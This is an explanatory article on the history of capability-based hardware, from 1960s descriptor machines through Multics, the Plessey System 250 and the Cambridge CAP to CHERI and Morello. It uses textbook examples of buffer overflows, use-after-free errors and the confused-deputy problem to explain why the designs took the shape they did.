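# Capability-based hardware from the 1970s research machines to CHERI and Morello

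## What a capability is

A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object, such as a block of memory or a file, together with the rights its holder has over that object. A program can use the object only if it holds a capability for it, and only in the ways those rights allow. Several groups built computers in the 1970s whose hardware enforced this rule. The approach left the mainstream in the 1980s and returned in 2010, when the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began a project called CHERI. The processor designer Arm later built Morello, a prototype chip based on the CHERI model. *CHERI*, a set of slides by the project team (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2022), dates the chip's first shipments to January 2022.

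### Memory, pointers and two common errors

A computer's memory is a row of numbered cells, each holding one byte. A cell's number is its address. Programs keep track of objects in memory by storing their addresses, and a stored address is called a pointer. In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and web browsers, a pointer on an ordinary processor is an integer. A program can add to it, overwrite it or build one from scratch, and the integer does not record where the object ends or whether the object still exists.

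Two kinds of mistake follow from this. The function below copies a piece of text into a space eight bytes long:

```c
void greet(char *input) {
    char name[8];              // room for eight characters
    int i = 0;
    while (input[i] != 0) {    // a zero marks the end of the text
        name[i] = input[i];    // nothing checks that i is below 8
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

Suppose the eight bytes of `name` occupy addresses 1000 to 1007. The expression `name[i]` means the byte at address 1000 + i. If someone supplies twenty characters, the loop writes past 1007, over whatever the compiler placed there. This is a buffer overflow. Compilers commonly keep the function's return address nearby, which is the address of the instruction where the processor resumes when the function ends. An attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can replace the return address and so choose what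 the processor runs next. Watson and colleagues point out that the C language never required the program to be able to do this. Nothing in the meaning of `greet` requires writing outside `name` or changing the address of code.

The other mistake concerns time. Programs ask for memory when they need it and hand it back when they have finished:

```c
char *session = malloc(32);    // ask for 32 bytes
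free(session);                 // hand them back
char *key = malloc(32);        // may receive the same 32 bytes
session[0] = 'X';              // may now overwrite part of key
```

After the second line, `session` still contains the old address. If the system gives the same bytes to `key`, two parts of the program use the same memory for different purposes, and an attacker who controls one can read or change the other's data. Engineers call this a use-after-free. GCVE's *Use After Free*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, listed 11,895 such vulnerabilities in September 2026.

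The overflow violates spatial memory safety, which forbids access outside an object's bounds. The use-after-free violates temporal memory safety, which forbids access to an object once the program has freed it.

People who argue for stronger memory protection usually cite a figure of 70%, which has more than one source. Microsoft reported in *What if we could eliminate an entire class of vulnerabilities* (2019) that memory-safety errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which it assigns a CVE (an entry in the public register of security flaws) each year. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) adds that this share had barely changed in over a decade, despite the tools and guidance the company gave its developers. The team behind Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, analysed 912 bugs of high or critical severity found in released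 versions since 2015. In *Memory safety*, it attributed around 70% of its serious bugs to mistakes with C and C++ pointers, and half of those were use-after-free errors.

Both counts cover large bodies of C and C++ code, and both measure flaws that people found and reported, not flaws that attackers used. The 70% share can also change. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share on Google's Android was above 70% from 2019 to 2021 and fell below 20% in 2025. He credits the fall to writing new code in safer languages, chiefly Rust, whose compiler rejects most errors of this kind. Older C++ code still causes problems. Six of the seven critical flaws that Google fixed in a June 2026 Chrome update were use-after-free errors, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome and Firefox Updated to Patch Critical, High-Severity Vulnerabilities*.

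### Pages and processes

Ordinary processors protect memory, but only in coarse units. The operating system runs each program as a process with its own private range of addresses. Whenever the program uses an address, a circuit called the memory-management unit translates it into a location in physical memory, using a table that the operating system maintains. Each table entry covers a page, a block of typically 4,096 bytes, and records where the page lies and whether the process may read it, write to it or run code from it. The process cannot reach physical memory that has no entry in the table, so a faulty word processor does not normally overwrite a web browser's memory.

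The arrangement gives little protection inside a process. The eight bytes of `name` and the return address near them usually sit on the same page, so the table cannot give them different permissions. All the functions in a program also share one table. Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984), the standard survey of the early machines, stresses that every procedure a conventional program calls can therefore reach everything the process can reach, including its files. A messaging program that uses somebody else's code to decode photographs gives that code access to the messages too.

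Developers can divide a program into several processes, as browser makers have done for years. The Chromium team says this approach has limits because the process is the smallest unit the browser can isolate, and processes use a lot of resources. The problem is worst on Android phones, where running more processes makes the system shut down background applications and tabs far more often. Chromium's network service, a large C++ component that parses data from anyone on the internet, handles many websites in one process. The team would like a separate copy for each site, but that would multiply the number of processes.

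These developers aim to follow the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should run with the fewest privileges its task requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that set much of the field's vocabulary, lists it as one of eight design principles. Watson and colleagues give the example of a malicious email attachment, which should not gain access to other attachments, the user's folders or the rest of the computer. Least privilege limits what an attacker can do with a bug in the code that opens the attachment, even one that nobody has discovered yet, but it does not remove the bug.

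### Capabilities and access-control lists

A capability, in Levy's account, contains an identifier for one object and a set of access rights that define which operations the holder may perform on it. The object may be a stretch of memory, a file, a printer or a channel for messages. To add a record to a file, a program calls the file system and presents its capability for that file. The file system uses the capability both to identify the file and to check whether the program may write to it. Programs can copy capabilities, pass them to procedures they call and send them to other users. They can also make a weaker version, such as a read-only one, to pass on. They cannot alter a capability's contents directly, because a program that could do so might grant itself access to anything.

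Most operating systems in use today rely mainly on another arrangement, the access-control list. The difference is easiest to see in a grid of users and objects, which Levy takes from the computer scientist Butler Lampson. Part of it looks like this:

| | File1 | File2 | Mailbox10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | read, write | none | send |
| Sandy | read | read | send, receive |

An access-control list is a column of the grid. The system stores a list of permitted users with Mailbox10, and looks for Fred's name on it when he tries to send. A capability list is a row. Fred holds capabilities for File1 and Mailbox10, and presents whichever he needs. He has no capability for File2, so he cannot even name it, whereas under access-control lists he could name it and be refused.

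Levy compares access lists and capabilities to two ways of guarding a safe-deposit box. A bank can keep a list of the people allowed to open the box and check each visitor's identity, or it can issue keys. Keys spare the bank most of the work, and the owner can lend one to a friend without visiting the bank. But the friend may lend it to someone else, and an owner who asks for the key back cannot be sure that nobody has copied it. With a list, the owner only has to ask the bank to remove a name. Revocation, or withdrawing access already granted, is therefore harder with capabilities, and designers have had to find special mechanisms for it.

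### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives a stronger reason than convenience to rebuild a computer around capabilities. It recounts what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone running it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also set up the compiler to record statistics about language use in STAT, a file in the same directory, and had given it permission to write to files in SYSX for that purpose. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system opened BILL because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging text replaced the billing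 records.

It is hard to say which line of code was at fault. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not check for the name SYSX, because that name did not exist when its programmers wrote that code, and some users might have had a legitimate reason to give it. A check for BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. In Hardy's view the code had been correct until the staff added the licence. From then on the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the licence, and it had no way to specify which to use for a given file.

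Tymshare first tried adding an operation that let a program "switch hats", selecting one authority or the other before it opened a file. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the operating system also controlled access to things other than files. By Hardy's last count, the conditions for opening a file had grown to an expression with fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Capabilities avoid this form of the problem. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and uses it to write statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses that one. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass, and a file name alone does not give access. Programmers can still make the compiler use the wrong capability, but they have to choose one each time. Watson and colleagues call this requirement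 the principle of intentional use.

Hardy was not neutral, since he was senior architect at Key Logic, the firm behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. He also claims that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, but he gives no measurements. His argument about the compiler does not depend on that claim, because a reader can follow each step of it.

An ordinary pointer has the same defect as the file name in Hardy's story. It designates a place in memory but carries no authority, so the processor checks only what the process as a whole may do. When `greet` writes to address 1008, the memory-management unit allows the write because the process may write to that page. A hardware capability for `name` would carry both the address and the limits 1000 and 1007, and the processor would block the write to the ninth byte.

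### Keeping capabilities unforgeable

A processor stores a capability as a pattern of bits, like everything else. If a program could write that pattern into memory as a number and then use it as a capability, the protection would be worthless. *Capability-Based Addressing* (Fabry, 1974) compared two solutions that were already known, and they remain the usual choices for hardware.

One method, which Fabry calls the partition approach, is to keep capabilities apart from everything else. The system designates each segment (a block of memory of stated length that it addresses and protects as a unit) to hold either capabilities or ordinary data. A protected segment of capabilities is a capability list in hardware form. The processor also has separate registers for capabilities and data, which are small stores for the values it is working on. Its instructions copy data only to data segments and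 data registers, and capabilities only to places reserved for capabilities.

The alternative is to store capabilities and data side by side and mark which is which. Every word of memory has an extra tag bit that ordinary instructions cannot set at will. Copying a word also copies its tag. Arithmetic works only on words tagged as data and always yields data, so no calculation can produce a capability. Before using a word as an address, the processor checks that it is tagged as a capability.

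Fabry considered partition and tagging equally expressive. Partition had practical advantages in 1974: it needed no additional bits in memory, it allowed capabilities to be longer than data words, and the operating system could always locate them. But most objects in ordinary programs contain both data and references to other objects, such as a customer record that points to a list of orders. Under partition, each such object needs two segments and additional capabilities to link them, and the system may have to fetch both segments from disk. Fabry reasoned that cheaper hardware would reduce the advantages of partition but leave this drawback in place, and he predicted that tags would prevail in the long run. CHERI supports his prediction to the extent that it uses tags, and its hardware clears the tag whenever ordinary data overwrites a capability.

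### Machines and dates

Capabilities grew out of the descriptor, an older kind of record that held a segment's location, length and permitted uses. The table therefore begins with machines that had descriptors, or the similar "codewords", but not full capabilities. Levy is the source for the systems up to 1981 and gives the year each was designed or introduced, so a date may be some time before the machine worked. Fabry notes that the Chicago machine was never completed. The dates for CHERI and Morello come from Watson and colleagues.

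| Year | System | Developer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Rice University Computer | Rice University | codewords |
| 1961 | B5000 | Burroughs | descriptors |
| 1964 | Basic Language Machine | International Computers Ltd | codewords |
| 1966 | Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor | MIT | capability design on paper |
| 1967 | PDP-1 time-sharing system | MIT | capabilities in software |
| 1967 | Magic Number Machine | University of Chicago | first capability hardware design |
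| 1968 | CAL-TSS | University of California, Berkeley | capabilities in software |
| 1969 | System 250 | Plessey | first industrial capability system |
| 1970 | CAP | University of Cambridge | capability hardware |
| 1971 | Hydra | Carnegie Mellon University | capabilities in software |
| 1975 | StarOS | Carnegie Mellon University | capabilities in software |
| 1978 | System/38 | IBM | commercial, with tag bits |
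| 1981 | iAPX 432 | Intel | commercial microprocessor |
| 2010 | CHERI (project begins) | Cambridge and SRI International | capability hardware with tag bits |
| 2022 | Morello (boards ship) | Arm | prototype processor using CHERI |

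## The first designs, 1959–1972

### Descriptors and codewords

The word "capability" dates from 1966, but some earlier computers reached memory through records that resembled capabilities. Levy describes them in *Early Descriptor Architectures*, a chapter of his survey. On the Burroughs B5000, introduced in 1961, every program had a Program Reference Table of up to 1,024 words. Each word held either a plain value or a descriptor, and a tag showed which. To read element 12 of an array, a program named the array's table entry and supplied the number 12. The processor compared 12 with the length in the descriptor, added 12 to the array's starting address and fetched the word.

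All memory references and procedure calls went through the table, so it determined what the program could access, much as a capability list does. But the hardware did not make the table read-only. Burroughs gave users no assembly language, which would have let them choose individual machine instructions, so protection depended on its compilers never producing code that tampered with a descriptor. Descriptors also contained physical addresses, and programs could copy descriptors onto the stack (the area for working values), so the operating system might have to search the stack for copies whenever it moved a segment.

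The Rice University Computer, begun in 1959, used codewords, which gave the address and length of a block of memory. A procedure could hand an array to another procedure by passing only its codeword. The hardware did not check an index against the length and enforced no memory protection. The machine ran one program at a time, so users did not need protection from each other.

The Basic Language Machine, which International Computers Ltd began designing in 1964, came closer. Its users could not alter a codeword, but they could derive an address from one and trim elements from either end of the block it covered. The experimental machine lasted until 1970 and led to no product.

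### Multics and its rings

Multics was a time-sharing system that MIT developed with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Telephone Laboratories. It was not a capability system, although it resembled one in protecting memory by segments and letting users build protected programs for one another. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes the design of the second-generation Multics processor.

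A Multics program addressed memory with two numbers, one for a segment and one for a word within it. The processor used the segment number to find an entry in a table belonging to the process. The entry gave the segment's location and three flags for read, write and execute permission. The supervisor, the core of the operating system, filled in the entry when it added the segment to the process, copying the permissions from the segment's access-control list.

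Flags alone give every program in a process the same access. Schroeder and Saltzer describe a case where this is not enough. User A wants to let user B consult some sensitive records, but only through one of A's programs, which logs each request. B's process must have access to the records while A's program is running, but not otherwise.

Rings provide this. Multics had eight, numbered 0 to 7, and code running in a lower-numbered ring could do everything that code in a higher-numbered ring of the same process could do, and usually more. A register held the number of the current ring. Each table entry held three ring numbers, R1, R2 and R3, in ascending order. If the flags allowed it, code could write to the segment from rings 0 to R1, read it from rings 0 to R2 and execute it from rings R1 to R2. Code in the rings above R2, up to R3, could only call the segment, and only at listed entry points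 called gates. Ordinary user programs ran in ring 4, so A could set up the auditing program like this:

| Segment | Flags | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's records | read, write | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A's auditing program | read, execute | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| B's program | read, execute | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If B's program tries to read the records directly, the processor blocks the access because the program runs in ring 4 and the records can be read only from ring 3 or lower. If it calls a gate in the auditing program, the processor switches to ring 3, where the auditing program can read the records, and switches back to ring 4 on return. On the earlier Multics hardware, the supervisor had to handle each ring crossing, so the designers had used rings sparingly.

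The design also dealt with one form of Hardy's confused deputy. B might pass the auditing program the address of a ring 3 file and ask it to write the results there. Multics pointers therefore carried a ring number, and the processor checked each reference against the highest-numbered ring that could have influenced the address. An address from B's program got only ring 4's access.

If B does not trust A either, no assignment of rings protects both. B wants A's program to process one file, but keeps other confidential files in the same process. A's program runs in ring 3 and can read anything that ring 4 can read, including those confidential files. Moving B's program to ring 2 would protect B's files but expose A's records. If both programs run in the same ring, each can read everything the other can. Protecting both would require each program to have a lower ring number than the other.

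Schroeder and Saltzer conceded that rings do not provide for "mutually suspicious programs" within a single process. They defended this restriction by arguing that nested rings are easy to understand, need very little extra hardware and barely reduce speed. They thought that supporting any number of unrelated protection domains (a domain is the set of objects that a running piece of code can reach) was still a difficult research problem. The Multics designers had originally seen rings as a natural extension of the usual division between supervisor and user, and only later recognised them as a restricted form of domains. They chose rings because rings solved their most pressing access control problems and were simple enough that the designers were confident of finishing the work.

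Multics was not a capability machine, because its addresses carried no authority to use a segment. Any program could form an address from any pair of numbers, and the processor then consulted a table that the supervisor had filled in according to the user's name. Levy explains in *Capability-Based Computer Systems* that only the operating system may load a segment descriptor in a conventional segmented system, whereas a program in a capability system may load a capability register itself, but the hardware accepts only a valid capability. He adds that a segment number is meaningful only within one process, while a capability refers to the same object whichever process holds it.

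### Dennis and Van Horn's proposal

In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT had already described a way to handle mutual distrust. Project MAC, the research programme that also produced Multics, supported their work. They specified the operations that a supervisor should offer on a computer shared by many users, but not how it would carry them out.

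Each running computation has a capability list, or C-list. Each capability in the list identifies an object and records how the computation may use it and whether the computation owns it. The object may be a segment, an input or output function, a directory or another computation. A segment's permitted uses are some combination of reading, writing and executing. A program refers to a capability by its position in the list, and the supervisor looks it up, so the program never handles the capability itself. Dennis and Van Horn used the term "sphere of protection" for the region that a C-list marks out. Later writers call it a protection domain.

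These are the main operations on spheres and capabilities:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| create sphere | makes a subordinate sphere with an empty C-list |
| grant | copies a capability into a subordinate's C-list, with the same or fewer rights |
| ungrant | removes a capability from a subordinate's C-list |
| create entry | makes a capability for calling a protected procedure |
| enter | calls a protected procedure and passes it one capability |

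A computation could grant only rights it held. The main proposed use of subordinate spheres was debugging. A programmer could run a faulty program with capabilities for only the segments it needed. If the program tried to access anything else, the supervisor suspended it and started a process in the parent sphere to handle the error. Ungrant also allowed limited revocation, since a computation could take capabilities back from spheres it had created.

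A protected procedure runs in its own protection domain, and other code can enter it only through a capability for it. Rings could not match this. When a program executes "enter", the supervisor suspends the program and starts a new process that uses the C-list of the procedure's creator. The supervisor adds two capabilities to that list. One refers to the suspended caller, so the procedure can return results and restart it, and the other is the capability the caller chose to pass.

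In the example of the audited records, A would give B an entry capability for the auditing program. B's program would call the auditing program and pass it a capability for the one file it should process. The auditing program could then reach A's records and that file, but none of B's other files, and B's program could never reach the records directly. Neither program's C-list would have to contain the other's. If the auditing program needed several objects, B could put capabilities for them in a directory and pass a capability for the directory.

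Levy discusses the proposal's weaknesses in *Early Capability Architectures*. Any user could obtain a capability for another user's main directory. The only safeguard was a mark on each entry that made it private or open to everyone, so users could not share an entry with one colleague and withhold it from another. An object also lasted as long as any capability for it existed, so the supervisor had to detect when the last one was gone. Otherwise, storage would gradually fill with objects that nobody could use.

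Dennis and Van Horn traced the C-list to the table in the Burroughs B5000, and Levy grants that in a sense only the terminology had changed. But their supervisor kept users from manipulating capabilities directly, whereas Burroughs had relied on its compilers for this protection. Capabilities could also refer to objects that outlived a program, and users could add their own protected services to the operating system's.

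### Three attempts to build it

Dennis's group at MIT built the first working version on a Digital Equipment PDP-1 with 12K words of memory and five typewriter terminals. It used capabilities only for large items such as terminals, tapes, drums and files, so memory protection did not depend on them. Its main addition was a six-bit number that a user-written service could put in the capabilities it issued. The holder could not change the number, and the service read it on each call to identify the object the caller meant. Levy classes this as an early form of sealing, in which a capability carries something that its holder cannot use or alter until an authorised party unseals it. Six bits limited each service to 64 objects, but the system had few users. Students worked on it until the mid-1970s.

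In 1967 a group at the University of Chicago set out to put capabilities into hardware. Their computer, the Magic Number Machine, was to have sixteen registers for data and six for capabilities. Before using a segment, a program would have to load a capability for it into a capability register. Each capability held the segment's starting address, its length, its type (data or capabilities), a code for the permitted uses and a code showing whether the segment was in main memory. For every access the hardware would add the program's offset to the starting address, then check that the result lay inside the segment, that the capability allowed the operation and that the segment was in main memory.

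The design was weaker than Dennis and Van Horn's in two ways. Capabilities contained physical addresses, which Dennis and Van Horn had advised against, so moving a segment meant searching for every capability that referred to it. The Chicago group also simplified protected procedures to make them faster. A called procedure gained access to its own private capabilities but kept access to everything its caller could reach. This protected the procedure from its caller but, like rings, did not protect the caller from the procedure.

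The group never finished the machine. Levy attributes this to a lack of funding and suggests that the project was too ambitious, since one computer was meant to serve the whole institute, support research and drive new kinds of peripheral equipment. Neither reason is evidence against capability addressing, but without a finished machine nobody could measure its overhead.

CAL-TSS, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, did produce such evidence. It started in the summer of 1968 and aimed to serve several hundred users of a Control Data 6400, an ordinary commercial computer with no hardware for capabilities. *An Overview of the CAL Time-Sharing System* describes the plan to introduce one general protection mechanism at a low level and build the rest of the operating system in layers on top of it.

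The Berkeley designers made objects easy to move and delete by keeping memory addresses out of capabilities. Each capability held an identifier that the system never reused and a position in a single Master Object Table. The table entry at that position held the object's current address and a copy of the identifier. To move an object, the supervisor updated the address in its entry. To delete one, the supervisor changed the identifier in the entry, and any remaining capabilities failed because their identifiers no longer matched it. This check prevented what C programmers now call use-after-free for all objects reached through capabilities.

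The project ended in the autumn of 1971, when it was clear that the system would not meet its service and performance goals, and the funding stopped. Levy cites appraisals that the designers later published and lists several causes of the failure. The hardware could confine a running program only with a single pair of registers, which marked the start and length of one block of memory. The machine had just 32K words of main memory, backed by a larger store from which it could not run programs, and managing transfers between the two became one of the main design problems.

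Other faults were the designers' own. They assumed that the objects managed by the innermost layer, including C-lists, would be short-lived, so they made no provision for keeping them on disk. Users could save files but not the capabilities that went with them, which led to many oddities in the rest of the system. The designers also built a way for a called service to receive a capability that its caller did not hold, but they did not see its value until after they had built the system, and they never used it.

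CAL-TSS is therefore evidence against building a general-purpose capability system in software on a computer of that kind. It is weaker evidence about capabilities in hardware, because much of the trouble came from the lack of hardware support and from how the system handled permanent storage.

### The Plessey System 250

The Plessey System 250, built by a British telecommunications company, was the first working capability computer and the first to be sold. According to Levy's *The Plessey System 250*, Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge sent a draft of his book on time-sharing to Jack Cotton at Plessey, who added capabilities to a design already under way. Wilkes's visits to Chicago also led to Cambridge's CAP computer. Robert Fabry, who had worked on the Chicago machine, later became a consultant to Plessey.

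The hardware combined Chicago's capability registers with a central table like Berkeley's. A program had eight registers for data and eight for capabilities. In memory, a capability took up one 24-bit word, with eight bits for access rights and sixteen for a position in the System Capability Table, enough to distinguish 65,536 entries. To use a segment, a program executed an instruction called "load capability", which worked as follows:

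1. The processor read the capability from a segment reserved for capabilities.
2. It looked up the table entry, which gave the segment's starting address and length along with a checksum for detecting errors.
3. It combined these with the access rights from the capability and put the result in a 48-bit capability register.

Later instructions used the register directly, and the processor checked each access against the length and the rights. Addresses appeared only in the table and in the registers of running processes, so the operating system had few places to search when it moved a segment. Unlike CAL-TSS, it could also save capabilities on disk, by replacing the table position with the segment's permanent disk address.

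The System 250 had no privileged mode, the state in which an ordinary processor lets its operating system do anything. Its operating system was a set of protected procedures, and any programmer could add more in the same way. To call one, a program used a capability that let it enter the procedure but not read the procedure's capability list.

England (1972), in *Architectural Features of System 250*, describes the computer as part of a programme to develop computer-controlled telephone exchanges. Cosserat, Hamer-Hodges and colleagues (1972), in *Plessey System 250 ICC Papers*, add message switching and radar control to its uses, and write that such work demands "fault security". The target was an average of 50 years between failures, and engineers had to be able to repair and upgrade an exchange while it was handling calls. Plessey therefore connected up to eight processors to a shared memory,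 so that any of them could take over another's work. But this meant a faulty processor could damage what the others were doing. Capabilities limited the damage because a process could access only the segments it needed, and errors often showed up as attempts to access something else.

Secrecy mattered less in a telephone exchange than on a time-sharing computer, where strangers ran their own programs side by side, and the hardware's design reflected this. When a program called a protected procedure, the hardware left five capability registers unchanged because they were a fast way to pass information. The procedure could then use any capabilities the caller had forgotten to clear, and the caller could use any that the procedure left behind when it returned. Levy calls this a potential security violation, and it undid part of the two-way protection that Dennis and Van Horn had designed.

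Capabilities also created a reliability problem. On an ordinary computer, a one-bit error in an address usually affects only the process that used it. An error in a capability could direct a program to any segment in the system, so all the hardware that stored or carried capabilities needed careful error checking.

Levy thinks the Plessey System 250 probably owed what success it had to its narrow purpose, which let the designers keep the mechanisms few and simple. The Chicago and Berkeley projects had both tried to provide a general service to a large community of users. British military communications systems were still using the System 250 when Levy published his survey in 1984.

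## The Cambridge CAP and Hydra, 1970–1980

Plessey used capabilities mainly to contain faults. In the 1970s two universities took on the larger problem, which Dennis and Van Horn had set out on paper, of letting people who distrust each other share a computer and still use each other's programs. The University of Cambridge built the CAP, a computer whose processor enforced the capability rules. Carnegie Mellon University enforced similar rules in software with Hydra, a kernel (the central part of an operating system) that ran on C.mmp, a group of linked PDP-11 minicomputers without capability hardware. Carnegie Mellon followed Hydra in 1975 with StarOS, another capability system in software.

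Roger Needham and Maurice Wilkes began planning the CAP in 1970, and people were using it by 1976. *The Cambridge CAP Computer and Its Operating System* (Wilkes and Needham, 1979) describes their aim of applying the principle of least privilege to every procedure at every moment. They cared more about reliability than about guarding against malice. Like Plessey, they expected tight limits on access to contain faults, and also hoped a faulty procedure's first stray access would show the programmer where the error was.

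Like the System 250, the CAP had no privileged mode. On an ordinary processor, registers that only the operating system can load define the memory a program may use. The CAP let any program use such registers but accepted only genuine capabilities in them. Wilkes and Needham compare the two methods to restricting who may load a gun and guarding its ammunition, either of which is enough to prevent unauthorised firing. Plessey's programmers loaded the System 250's capability registers with an explicit instruction. Needham decided that the CAP should load its registers automatically whenever a program referred to a capability, which hid them from programs and shaped the rest of the design.

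### One memory access on the CAP

An address on the CAP had three parts. In the address 4/3/26, the 4 selected one of up to 16 capability segments, the 3 selected a capability in that segment, and the 26 selected a word in the segment that the capability referred to. Each capability segment held up to 256 capabilities, so a running procedure could name at most 4,096 segments at a time.

A capability on the CAP pointed to an entry in the process resource list and did not contain a memory address. This list was a table of everything the process could use. Processes formed a tree, and the entry pointed to a capability belonging to the parent process, which pointed to an entry in the parent's resource list. The chain ended with the master coordinator, which was at the top of the tree and controlled the whole machine. Only its table, the master resource list, contained memory addresses.

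Each record along the way could narrow the access. It gave a length, a set of permitted uses and a starting point, which the processor counted from the start of the block that the next record described. Suppose a user's process, one level below the master coordinator, wants to read word 4/3/26, and the records contain these invented values:

| Step | Record | Start | Length | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
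| 1 | capability 3 in the process's capability segment 4 | 100 | 50 | read |
| 2 | entry in the process resource list | 0 | 1,000 | read, write |
| 3 | capability belonging to the master coordinator | 200 | 2,000 | read, write |
| 4 | entry in the master resource list | 40,000 | 8,000 | read, write |

The processor adds the four starting points and the 26 to get address 40,326. It allows the access because 26 is less than 50 and all four records permit reading. An attempt to write to the same word would fail at the first record.

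According to Levy's *The Cambridge CAP Computer*, a user process needed four extra memory references, to two capabilities and two resource-list entries, before it could fetch a word from memory. Each further level of the process tree would have added two more. The System 250 needed only two, to a capability and an entry in its central table.

The designers accepted the longer chain because it let any process manage the processes below it. On other capability systems, a parent process had to go through the supervisor to give its child a capability. On the CAP, the parent could write directly into the child's resource list and capability segments as if they were ordinary data. The parent still could not grant access it lacked, because the entries it wrote could refer only to things it held, and the processor removed any excess rights when it followed the chain.

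### The capability unit

The CAP's capability unit had 64 internal registers, each of which stored the result of an earlier translation, so the machine did not have to repeat all four steps for every access. After the access above, one register would contain the starting address 40,300, the length 50, permission to read, and a label showing that these values came from capability 3 in segment 4.

When a program next used an address beginning 4/3, the unit searched its registers, four at a time, for that label. If it found a match, it checked the permission and the length, added the offset to the starting address and accessed the word. If there was no match, the processor used its microprogram, the built-in set of elementary steps that made up its instructions. The microprogram followed the chain through memory, stored the result in a register, overwriting an older one if necessary, and tried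 the instruction again. If a capability needed for the search was also missing, the microprogram abandoned the search and loaded that capability first, so a single instruction might start several times before it succeeded.

Wilkes and Needham had expected the capability unit's 64 registers to be generous but found them only adequate. To hold the capability for a data segment, the unit also had to hold one for the capability segment it came from, and others for the resource lists and status records of the process and its parent. Levy concludes that large process trees would have been impractical with a unit of this size. Capabilities also had different names in different procedures, so the unit might store several copies of the same translation. Almost every procedure used the run-time system of the CAP's main programming language, and each of that system's segments took up a register for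 each name.

If a parent changed a capability, the unit also had to discard every stored translation that depended on it, or a child might go on using access that the parent had withdrawn. Conventional processors with page tables also have to discard stored translations when a table changes, but only the operating system can change one. Users' programs on the CAP could change capabilities, so the hardware had to discard translations more often.

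### Calling a protected procedure

A program on the CAP was a collection of protected procedures, and the process was always running in one of them. Each could have its own private capabilities. By convention a procedure used six of the sixteen possible capability segments, which the designers referred to by letters:

- G held global capabilities, which stayed the same throughout the life of the process.
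- A held the capabilities that the caller had passed as arguments.
- N held arguments that the procedure was preparing for its own next call.
- P held capabilities for the procedure's code and for data shared by everyone who used it.
- I held capabilities for working space that belonged to this particular process.
- R held capabilities for data that belonged permanently to this copy of the procedure.

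The process base, a status record for the process, showed where in the process resource list to find each of these segments. To call a protected procedure, a program needed an enter capability for it and executed the ENTER instruction. The enter capability led to the resource-list positions of the new procedure's P, I and R segments. As on the System 250, this capability let the caller enter the procedure but not use its segments.

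In Wilkes and Needham's example, the three numbers are 11, 15 and 10. The table shows the positions recorded in the process base before the call, after ENTER, and after the new procedure executes MAKEIND, the instruction that creates a new N segment.

| Segment | Before the call | After ENTER | After MAKEIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| N | 3 | none | 2 |
| P | 6 | 11 | 11 |
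| I | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| R | 7 | 10 | 10 |

ENTER first saved the caller's positions and its place in the code on a protected stack. It then moved the 3 from N to A, so that the new procedure received the arguments the caller had prepared. Next it copied 11, 15 and 10 into the entries for P, I and R, and jumped to the start of the code that P gave access to. A RETURN instruction reversed these steps. The call stayed within the same process, whereas Dennis and Van Horn had proposed starting a new process for each such call.

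The mechanism could protect both users in the case of the audited records, which the rings of Multics could not handle. The auditing program's R segment would hold the capability for user A's records, and user B's program would use its N segment to pass a capability for one file. The auditing program would have no access to B's own P, I and R segments. Unlike programs on the System 250, CAP programs had no registers where a capability could be left behind, although both programs could still use the G segment.

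As on the System 250, the hardware gave the operating system's own protected procedures no special status, but a few of them held very powerful capabilities. Wilkes and Needham compare one of these procedures to the Royal Mint, because it could legally do what would be forgery elsewhere. It held two capabilities for the same segment, one to treat it as data and one to treat it as a store of capabilities, so it could write a pattern of bits and then use it as a capability.

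Each procedure was a separate program with a complete list of what it needed, so programmers could rewrite one without changing the others. Wilkes and Needham had not fully appreciated this benefit at first. They found it unusually easy to restructure the system, for example by turning a service that ran inside the user's process into a separate process.

### What the Cambridge group concluded

The process tree disappointed its designers. In 1970 they had held the common view that a large time-sharing system should let users divide their share of the machine among others. A programming teacher, for instance, might allot computer time to students without involving the system's managers. The designers therefore allowed any process to act as coordinator for a further set of processes, to any depth.

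One obstacle was giving processes lower in the tree efficient access to the central filing system. Another was a leak the designers discovered in their own scheme. Suppose a protected procedure has access to a confidential table but gives callers only statistical summaries. A user with an enter capability for the procedure writes a coordinator, sets up a subprocess below it and passes the capability down. The subprocess calls the procedure repeatedly until a signal from a device interrupts it while it is inside the procedure. The processor then saves its working registers in the subprocess's status record. The user's coordinator is entitled to read that record, which may contain part of the table or a clue to reaching the rest.

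The obvious remedy, forbidding processes to pass enter capabilities down the tree, would have prevented a subprocess from calling the system's own procedures, leaving its programmer almost as badly off as on a bare machine. Wilkes and Needham judged this "fatal" to the hierarchy as they had designed it. They thought storing the status of every process centrally would avoid the leak, but they did not rebuild the CAP that way. The working system had two levels, the master coordinator and the processes directly below it.

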